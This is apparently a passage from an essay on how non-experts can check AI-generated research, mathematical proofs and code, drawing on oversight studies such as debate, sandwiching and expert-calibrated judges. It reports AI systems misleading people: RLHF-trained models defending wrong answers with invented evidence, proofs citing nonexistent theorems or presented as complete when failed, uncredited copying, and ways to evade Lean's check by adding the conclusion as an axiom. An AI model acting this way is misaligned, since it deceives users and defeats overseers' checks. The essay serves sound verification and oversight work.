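| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure. They also ended up lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The reviewers thought both groups of researchers had followed the original ideas equally faithfully, so careless work on the AI ideas is unlikely to explain the fall.

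The reviewers' comments suggest that they went wrong because they often assumed a proposed method would work. One wrote that a project would be worth publishing at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that their success was very hard to predict. Once there were results, reviewers noticed that a method barely improved on a simple one, that nobody had compared it with the obvious alternatives, or that it needed too much computing power. They had rarely mentioned most of these weaknesses when reading the proposals.

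Some AI proposals also called for more work than anyone was likely to do. One proposed recruiting native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used another language model instead because it was cheaper, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for this. Six projects based on AI ideas were changed in this way, and none based on human ideas were. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell more than the human ideas' scores.

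Field experts' marks for the AI proposals had little connection with how the projects turned out, and the AI ideas they rated more exciting tended to do somewhat worse. An outsider who reads the finished paper has one advantage over an expert who has only the proposal, because the outsider can see whether the method worked, provided somebody has tested it fairly.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

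In a later study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the judges had already answered the same questions themselves. They were researchers who had submitted two papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. One paper was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was meant for.

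Kirgis and colleagues gave the central question of each paper to an AI agent, a system that can plan work, write programs and run experiments. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model access and additional computing power. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for the conference. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

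Much of the agents' work might impress an outsider. They surveyed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden anything. When early tests failed, the agents dropped their more exciting claims and reported negative results instead.

One of those negative results depended on an error that a scientist from almost any field could have found. The agent tried six ways of using a model's internal workings to detect a change in the data, found that none helped, and concluded that the internal workings offered no advantage. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A reader does not need to know anything about the models to see that other methods might still work.

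Nguyen's complaint that parts of the paper repeated earlier work is different, because only someone who knew that work could have made it. His colleague David Africa also needed knowledge of the field to object that the agent on the other project had chosen its methods strangely. An outsider could have noticed that this second paper cited 16 works and had no figures in its main text, while the human authors' paper cited 52 and had 15 figures. Both AI papers were also too long for the conference and very hard to read, even after the researchers had asked for a clearer version. These faults were useful warnings, but an agent could fix most of them without improving the research.

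The agents also asked AI systems to review their drafts. These reviews mentioned many of the faults that the human experts later thought most serious, but mixed them with many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They mostly responded by qualifying their claims instead of designing better experiments. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight. An outsider with the same reviews would have had no better basis for deciding which faults were fatal and which reviewer to believe.

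The study also does not show that the AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad. The agents' own reviewer correctly never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Rejecting everything would also have matched the record of the physicists in Collins's survey about Clapham's paper.

The human verdicts also need some caution. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and the physicians in the medical study marked AI answers lower when they knew the source. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Conference reviewing is unreliable even without these problems. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the reviewers here gave specific reasons and were confident in them, and a second run on one of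 the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same failings.

Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy to predict the results. Nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but the agents fixed every error except a known bug in the software that ran them. The collaborators were better at predicting the agents' poor research judgement. Evidently, people can know a lot about AI systems without knowing which parts of a particular piece of work to check.

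### Proofs that looked correct

A finished proof contains the whole argument for its conclusion, so in principle a reader can check it without trusting anyone. The First Proof project has shown how hard this is in practice. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research, with encrypted answers, to see how AI systems would do on problems whose solutions nobody had published (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026).

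OpenAI tried all ten First Proof problems with an unreleased model. Scientific American reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six of the solutions had "a high chance of being correct". Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of them. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days after the solutions, named five that OpenAI still thought likely to be right. The company had at first thought its proof for the second problem was likely to be right too, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

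The people who first accepted that proof had mathematical training. OpenAI employs trained mathematicians, and outside experts gave it feedback on some of the attempts. One of its researchers, James Lee, said the team was especially pleased with two other solutions because they came from fields familiar to many of them, which suggests that some of the problems came from less familiar fields. If the second problem was one of those, specialists in neighbouring fields accepted a false proof. OpenAI does not say who checked the proof or how carefully.

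The public sent in many more attempts. Scientific American called most of them "very convincing nonsense". Almost as soon as the official answers came out, experts began to question several submissions that had looked credible. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Google and OpenAI together at least partly solved eight problems, compared with three for the public.

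For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited about 30 referees. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers considered human referees essential because AI systems can take unusual routes to a solution and may invent answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four systems produced 39 solutions to ten new problems, and that at least two specialists judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. If a solution had a mathematical gap, the referees had to decide whether they would trust a competent mathematician to repair it without checking the repair themselves. Scientific American noted that some answers fell on the edge of this "somewhat murky threshold".

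Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and 17 of the 39 solutions passed. One solution to a problem about equations with random noise used a new approach that impressed the referees. The systems tested were models publicly available in late May 2026 and systems built on them, and companies have since released stronger ones.

An outsider given the 39 solutions would have had to separate the 17 from the other 22. The referees' reports suggest the writing would often have been a poor guide.

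| Problem and system | How the solution read | What the referees decided |
|---|---|---|
| Matroids, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Generally lucid | Rejected, because the most important step was missing |
| Random equations, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Claimed a complete proof and pointed out the key step | Rejected, because the key step misquoted a known result |
| Metric geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Derived the answer from a theorem in an earlier paper | Rejected, because the earlier paper has no such theorem |
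| Combinatorial topology, UCLA's system | Far too long, with a central term left undefined | Passed, because the mathematics was correct |
| Lattice theory, UCLA's system | Technical steps tangled together and hard to check | Passed as essentially flawless |

The mistake in the random-equations proof is the sort that outsiders are least likely to find. The proof used a published result as though it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which in mathematics allows exceptions on a negligibly small set. The whole difficulty of the problem was in those exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues say the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate".

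The metric-geometry mistake was much easier to find, at least in principle. ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was practically the same as the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. Someone who could not follow the geometry could have opened Guth's paper and seen that the proposition with the cited number was a different statement. Checking citations takes patience more than expertise, although deciding whether a differently worded theorem is equivalent takes some mathematics.

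Abouzaid and colleagues also noticed that the systems tended to prove the routine parts in great detail and hurry over the hardest ones, sometimes remarking that a claim followed from "standard arguments". A reader who takes detail as a sign of care would be reassured in the wrong places. An outsider who knows this could look for the steps given little detail and ask a specialist about them. But specialists also skip steps that really are standard, and only someone from the field can tell which those are.

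Correct proofs could still mislead an outsider about what the system had contributed. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, had published for a related conjecture. One followed parts of his paper line by line, including his terminology and the letters he used as labels, without citing it. The referees, one of whom was apparently Schwartz, recognised the source at once. An outsider would probably have credited the argument to the system.

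Some of the failed attempts took readers much less work to assess because they were openly presented as incomplete. One of the metric-geometry solutions was clearly labelled as not proving the result, and the referees found real progress in it. But readers cannot rely on such labels. ChatGPT, for example, presented its failed proof about random equations as complete.

None of these studies gave the same AI work to practitioners, neighbouring specialists and lay people. Such a comparison would show how much referred expertise helps in judging AI output, and First Proof already has most of what is needed to run one. Its organisers planned a third round for August to October 2026. Before publishing the referees' verdicts, they could show the new solutions to mathematicians from other branches and to scientists who are not mathematicians, and then count how many wrong proofs each group accepted.

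### Training on approval

The judge's skill affects the quality of AI work when developers use people's judgements to train the system. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those they preferred. This makes the model more accurate if the judges can recognise correct answers, but if they sometimes approve wrong ones, training also rewards whatever made those answers convincing.

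Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them correct, and a judge accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge accepts 45 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so 69 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. If training then makes the wrong answers more persuasive without making any more of them right, and the judge accepts 70 per cent of them, only 56 per cent of the accepted answers are correct.

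| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct answers accepted | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 35 |
| All answers accepted | 65 | 80 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 69% | 56% |

The judge's approval has become less useful to the person relying on it. It used to multiply the odds that an answer was correct by 2.25, and now it multiplies them by less than 1.3. Measured by approval, the model would still appear to have improved, because the number of accepted answers rose from 65 to 80.

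Training normally also makes a model more accurate, which makes the accepted answers more reliable. In this example, the model would have to get about 64 of its 100 answers right for the accepted answers to be as reliable as they were before. A company could therefore improve its model a good deal and leave its users no better off when they rely on their own judgement.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used a standard version of RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the answers. Training made the models better at convincing people but not at doing the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs, less than the 30 in the example above.

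The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests the judges wrote. Nobody had intended to make the models deceptive, but the judges were short of time, and the models came to make the kinds of mistakes that people in a hurry miss.

These models are old, and the time limits made judging harder than it has to be. Developers now also train models on problems where a computer can check the result, which rewards correct answers whether or not they persuade a person. But much of what people ask for, such as advice, reviews and research plans, cannot be checked automatically, and the graduate students were right to distinguish code they could run from text they could not test.

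Users' preferences may add to the problem. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) analysed 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. They used a language model to estimate how much each user and the system seemed to know about the subject, and how satisfied the user was. The model classed 64 per cent of the users as novices and rated the system as proficient or expert in 77 per cent of the conversations. Users tended to be more satisfied when the system's answers showed a high level of expertise, whatever their own level.

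This is only a correlation, and a model estimated both the knowledge and the satisfaction. Palta and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were right. If the pattern holds, though, a company that trains its system to satisfy users will reward answers that sound expert to people who mostly cannot tell whether the answers really are expert. Some of the extra satisfaction may be justified, since a higher-level answer may also be better.

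Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is limited evidence about technical judgement, because giving to a charity is not correct or incorrect in the way a proof is, and someone reading a proof can stop at a step and check it, or ask someone else to.

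An outsider who cannot check the steps of an argument can, as Goldman suggested, judge by how well each side answers objections. Debate champions are unusually good at answering objections, whether or not they are right. If an AI system can outdo them, its success in an argument is very weak evidence that its proof, diagnosis or program is correct.

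## Checks that need less knowledge of the field

Some work can pass or fail a test regardless of how persuasive it is. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes an example from August 2026, when Levent Alpöge and two colleagues used Claude to find new Hadamard matrices. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. One of the new tables has 668 rows, the smallest size for which nobody had found one. A short program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in seconds, and the person who runs it does not need to know how anyone found the table.

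That person still relies on mathematicians to supply the definition and to say that nobody had found such a table before. Other checks also replace only part of an outsider's judgement.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Knowledge of the field still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | An example that supposedly has some property | Whether it has the property | The right definition, and whether the example is new or important |
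| Proof assistant | A statement and its proof, both in a formal language | Whether the proof establishes that statement | Whether the statement means what its author intended |
| Automatic tests | A program, with inputs and expected results | Which tests the program passes | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| Non-expert with an AI model | A question and a conversation with the model | The non-expert's answer | What to tell the model, and which of its suggestions to believe |
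| Debate | A question and two models arguing for opposite answers | The judge's choice between them | Enough to follow the point that decides the matter |
| AI judge | The work and a set of written standards | A score or a label | Experts to write the standards and mark examples |

### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. The user writes a statement, then a proof of it that uses only definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. Most theorems have conditions. If a theorem holds only for positive numbers, a proof that applies it to some number must also prove that the number is positive. Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, checks that every condition of every step has been proved, so nobody can get past a hard step by calling it standard. Anyone who tried to translate ChatGPT's failed First Proof solution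 about random equations into Lean would have got stuck at the step that misused a published result.

People can leave a gap in a Lean proof with the word `sorry`, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes ways around this check. For instance, someone can add the desired conclusion as an axiom and then cite it. A bug in older versions of Lean also made at least three proofs by one AI model appear complete when they were not. Developers have fixed the bug, and a separate tool now allows only a conservative set of axioms. An outsider can ask for the results of these checks without understanding the theorem.

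### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check that this statement means what its author intended. Suppose somebody wants to prove that a shop can never make a loss, and writes this in Lean:

`theorem no_loss (takings costs : ℕ) : 0 ≤ takings - costs := Nat.zero_le _`

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, 0, 1, 2 and so on. They include no negative numbers, so Lean's subtraction for them stops at zero, and 2 − 3 gives 0. In the formal version, a shop that takes £2 and spends £3 breaks even. Lean therefore accepts the proof, although real shops do make losses. With ℤ, the integers, the statement would be false and so unprovable. The name `no_loss` may reassure a reader, but it doesn't affect what Lean checks.

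Mistakes in real work are harder to spot. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined one problem whose formal version required that no number smaller than N have a certain property. Under the definition used, one of those smaller numbers trivially had it. Nothing could meet the requirement, so Lean would have accepted a proof of any conclusion. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used collections of formal problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a computer could prove that something was wrong. These totals count some problems several times because the versions overlap.

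A formal statement can also be true but weaker than the intended one. The AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of one of Erdős's problems that was easier than the problem Erdős had in mind. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

*Paper2Lean* (2026) gives some idea of how often translation goes wrong. An AI system translated 20 research papers into Lean, with complete proofs. Four experts in mathematical optimisation who had experience of Lean then compared 494 items with the original papers. They judged 473 faithful to the source, but Lean had accepted the other 21 too.

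AI systems can help with this comparison but do not yet replace the people who make it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to look for such mismatches in a set of problems with known errors. It found 91 per cent of the errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct. *M2F* (2026), which describes another translation system, treats human review as the only safeguard for meaning, because AI reviewers may share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the statements.

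*AI4SLT* (2026) reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of review by the project's AI agent before a person found them by constructing counterexamples. In each case the agent had kept reporting that it could not finish the proof, a warning that even an outsider could notice. But this warning appears only when the statement is false. A statement that is true but too weak, like the Erdős problem, may be easier to prove than the right one.

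Checking what a formal statement means usually takes much less reading than checking its proof. Liu reports that on 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, which he had found with Claude. He released it as a Lean file of reportedly 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Nobody can read that much, but mathematicians need to read only the final statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms to know what Lean has checked. Thousands of people know what the Riemann hypothesis says, but perhaps only a few dozen could confirm that the formal statement of a new result in a small specialty is right.

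### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs for all of them, and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, produced by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

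Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 others, correcting proofs, hypotheses and citations. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit had found the problems. A sign error is easy to overlook on page 40 of a manuscript, but the kernel would reject it.

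Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about proofs that have no Lean version. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking agent he works on, examined 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in each that the company's own model had overlooked. Such mistakes can be trivial, and Liu has an interest in the tool's success, but the result is a reason not to treat an AI system's approval of its own work as a check. In another of Liu's examples, three leading AI systems went through a number theory paper for 12 rounds without finding an error, and OSVerify then found one.

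Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the 372 groups for ideas that mathematicians could reuse, but did not certify the proofs. Many readers have struggled with the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had looked at cited other people's work better than earlier AI papers did.

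Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, tried the easiest check for an outsider, which is to ask another AI model. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol called one prominent result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That response is hard to use without knowing how often the model responds the same way to correct proofs.

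Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders as well as mathematicians. A list of successes does not show how often the model produced a convincing proof that later turned out to be wrong, and people need to know that before relying on its next proof.

### When the paper and the formal proof differ

A Lean proof can be correct even when the written proof it accompanies is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example. They took the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, wrote a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked ChatGPT to turn this proof into Lean. ChatGPT's Lean proof used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, and a careless reader could have concluded that the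 original proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time, along with a Lean version of about 230,000 lines. In one lemma of the written paper, an estimate requires control of four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker, and its calculation is slightly different. Elsewhere the two versions prove different bounds by different arguments.

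Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to anyone who wants to use a lemma from the paper, because Lean may never have checked that lemma.

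Liu distinguishes the problem OpenAI addressed, in which an outside force acts on the fluid, from the problem without one. He adds that people have disputed whether the formal statement captures the informal one. News reports often described the result simply as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so an outsider who had read them and knew that Lean had accepted the proof could easily have been wrong about what OpenAI had proved.

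### Testing programs

Most software has no formal proof, and people check it by running it. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 bugs and feature requests from real open-source projects. An AI system receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a change. Automatic tests, mostly taken from the projects, then check whether the change works. Someone who cannot program can read the score.

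In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, a test might call a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct program that used another name would fail. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The audited problems were not typical, but even if all the others were sound, about 16 per cent of the 500 would have faulty tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

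Tests can also fail by accepting poor work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, 2025). The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38 per cent of the time, but METR reviewed the passing code and found none of it ready to use. The usual problems were missing tests, missing documentation and untidy code, which METR estimated would take a person just under half an hour on average to fix.

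For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed the human-written changes that those projects had originally accepted. They approved only 68 per cent of these, so their verdicts were fairly strict or fairly inconsistent. After allowing for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy, but others broke something else or did not solve the problem.

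These changes came from systems released between 2024 and late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Unlike a human programmer, the systems also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. Still, the maintainers knew how the rest of the project worked and what its users expected, so they noticed faults that the tests had missed. An outsider who relies on tests needs someone with that knowledge to write them, or at least to say what they leave out.

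### Sandwiching

Another approach is to help non-experts judge better. Researchers test such help with a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and called *sandwiching*. They choose a task on which an AI model knows more than the non-experts in some respects but less than experts in the field, so the model is sandwiched between the two groups. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the results.

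Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice questions, some on specialist subjects and some about passages too long to read in the time available. They could chat with a model they knew was unreliable. They did substantially better than the model alone, and also better than people without it. This suggested that people could pick out some of the model's mistakes in subjects they did not know.

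A larger study with newer models had a much worse result. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), which Nature Medicine published in 2026 under another title, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios for which doctors had already agreed the answers. Some participants used one of three language models, and the rest used any source they liked. The models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, no better than the other participants.

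The two studies probably had different results because Bean's non-experts had to contribute more. Bowman's participants had a complete question and a short list of possible answers, whereas Bean's had to decide which symptoms to mention and then choose among the conditions the model suggested. They often left out important details or did not pick the right suggestion. Outsiders who judge technical work are usually closer to Bean's participants, because nobody has written the right question for them. The models in Bean's study date from 2024, and a newer one might ask the user more questions.

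### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. The hope is that each model will expose the other's mistakes, and that a lie will be harder to defend than the truth. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. In the study by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing, and the lack of an opponent may explain the difference.

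Khan's judges, however, could have understood the story if they had been given it, and a tool confirmed that the debaters' quotations came from it. Somebody who cannot follow an equation gains much less from seeing it quoted. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker models as judges and included subjects such as mathematics, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate clearly helped when the judge lacked a text, but on the other tasks the judge sometimes did just as well answering alone.

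Later results are also mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge statements about COVID-19. Those who heard two AI advisers on opposite sides were about 10 per cent more accurate than those who heard one, and even people who began as sceptics improved a little. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker model could oversee a much stronger one in several games. When the stronger model's advantage was equivalent to that of a chess player who takes about ten of every eleven points, the overseer succeeded in 51.7 per cent of debates, but in only 10 per cent of attempts to find a flaw deliberately planted in a program.

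Debate also has a theoretical difficulty, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false argument into so many steps that the honest debater knows it is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) propose new rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and prove that these avoid the problem under certain assumptions. The proof applies to ideal debaters, and an outsider cannot yet assume that it holds for real ones.

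### AI judges that follow experts' standards

Experts can also write down how they judge, so that an AI system can apply their standards to far more work than they could read. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for judging answers about the news. All five authors are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds these systems, so they are assessing their own method. They argue that AI companies cannot credibly grade their own products, and this argument also applies to Forum AI.

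Goldfarb and colleagues first interviewed senior experts, who evaluated particular AI answers and explained their reasons. People often cannot state the rules they follow until they have a case in front of them, so this is a sensible way to draw out tacit knowledge. A small group turned the interviews into written standards. Other experts then applied the standards to a set of examples, and the team adjusted the AI judge until its labels agreed with those experts' labels.

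The main test concerned the sources that AI answers cite. The AI judge had to place each source in one of six categories, such as scholarly or commercial, and say whether a government controlled it. Two experts who had not written the standards agreed well on the categories (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and moderately on government control (0.69). Against the experts' agreed answers, the AI judge scored 0.81 for categories and 0.97 for government control, on a measure that accounts for both missed and wrong labels and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.86 for judging whether an answer was politically neutral.

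Goldfarb and colleagues also compared the judge with two AI systems that had no expert guidance and had written their own standards.

| Agreement with the experts | Claude with experts' standards | Claude alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources by quality (1 is the same order) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Identifying bad sources (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole answers by their sources | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
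| Average error in an answer's score, out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The improvement is large, but this is not a simple comparison of one judge before and after calibration. The unguided systems did not know the experts' categories, on which the definition of a bad source depended. They could look at examples but not at the experts' labels, and could revise their work only once. The experiment shows that a system is unlikely to guess a panel's definitions, which is a narrower finding than Goldfarb and colleagues' conclusion that clever prompting cannot replace expert reasoning.

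Even the guided judge's rankings of whole answers agreed only weakly with the experts' rankings. Goldfarb and colleagues have not yet published a test of how well it checks whether an answer's claims are true, which is what most outsiders would want from it. The judge can also only be as good as its panel. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among experts is not the same as truth, and that a different panel might have set different standards.

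Getting the experts to take part is also difficult. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) studied a team at an American university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team for 12 weeks in summer 2025 and observed about 71 hours of its work. Consultants from the university's teaching centre supplied model conversations and helped write the criteria for good answers.

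The consultants grew tired of repetitive tasks, and some found it hard to design criteria for AI because they knew too little about it. They also worried about what would happen to their knowledge once it was in the training data. When the team could not get enough material from them, it generated more artificially, and it used a mix of experts, developers and AI judges to evaluate the chatbot. This was one small team, and other projects may manage better. An outsider who hears that experts designed an evaluation should ask how much of it the experts did themselves and whether they checked the AI judge's verdicts.

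### A procedure for an outsider

Before judging an AI system's work, an outsider can test their own judgement. They can ask a practitioner for right and wrong examples of similar work, and judge them without seeing the answers. The wrong examples should contain mistakes that AI systems really make, since crude errors would make the test too easy. An outsider who accepts wrong examples nearly as often as right ones should not rely on their own impression. Even someone who rejects 20 wrong examples out of 20 might accept as many as 14 per cent of such mistakes in the long run.

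The evidence for this step is indirect. In Shekar's study, readers of medical answers were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so people evidently cannot rely on their confidence instead. Forum AI gives its own experts examples with known answers before they join a panel. But there seems to be no experiment showing that outsiders who test themselves this way make better decisions afterwards.

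The outsider can then separate the claims in the work that have a check from the rest. They can open a cited paper to see whether it contains the quoted theorem, redo a calculation, or run a program on cases its author has not seen. If there is a Lean proof, they can ask which axioms it uses and who has compared the formal statement with the written one. The evidence for individual checks is strong. Opening the cited paper would have exposed one of the false proofs in First Proof. The danger is in assuming that a check covers more than it does, as METR's maintainers showed with programs that had passed their tests.

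Everything else should go to practitioners, with a specific question where possible. A specialist may need weeks to answer "Is this proof correct?" but only an hour to answer "Does this line of Lean mean what the abstract claims?" or "Is this step really standard?" The experts in Szymanski's study tired of repetitive work, and nobody has time to referee hundreds of manuscripts, so it makes sense to settle whatever a machine can settle before asking specialists.

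Good evidence also supports this step, since First Proof's referees and METR's maintainers both caught serious faults that the writing or the tests had hidden. But practitioners are not perfectly reliable, and the maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. For an important decision, it is worth asking two practitioners who have not discussed the work with each other. If no practitioner is available, the outsider can still use the parts that passed a check, but should not build anything important on the rest.
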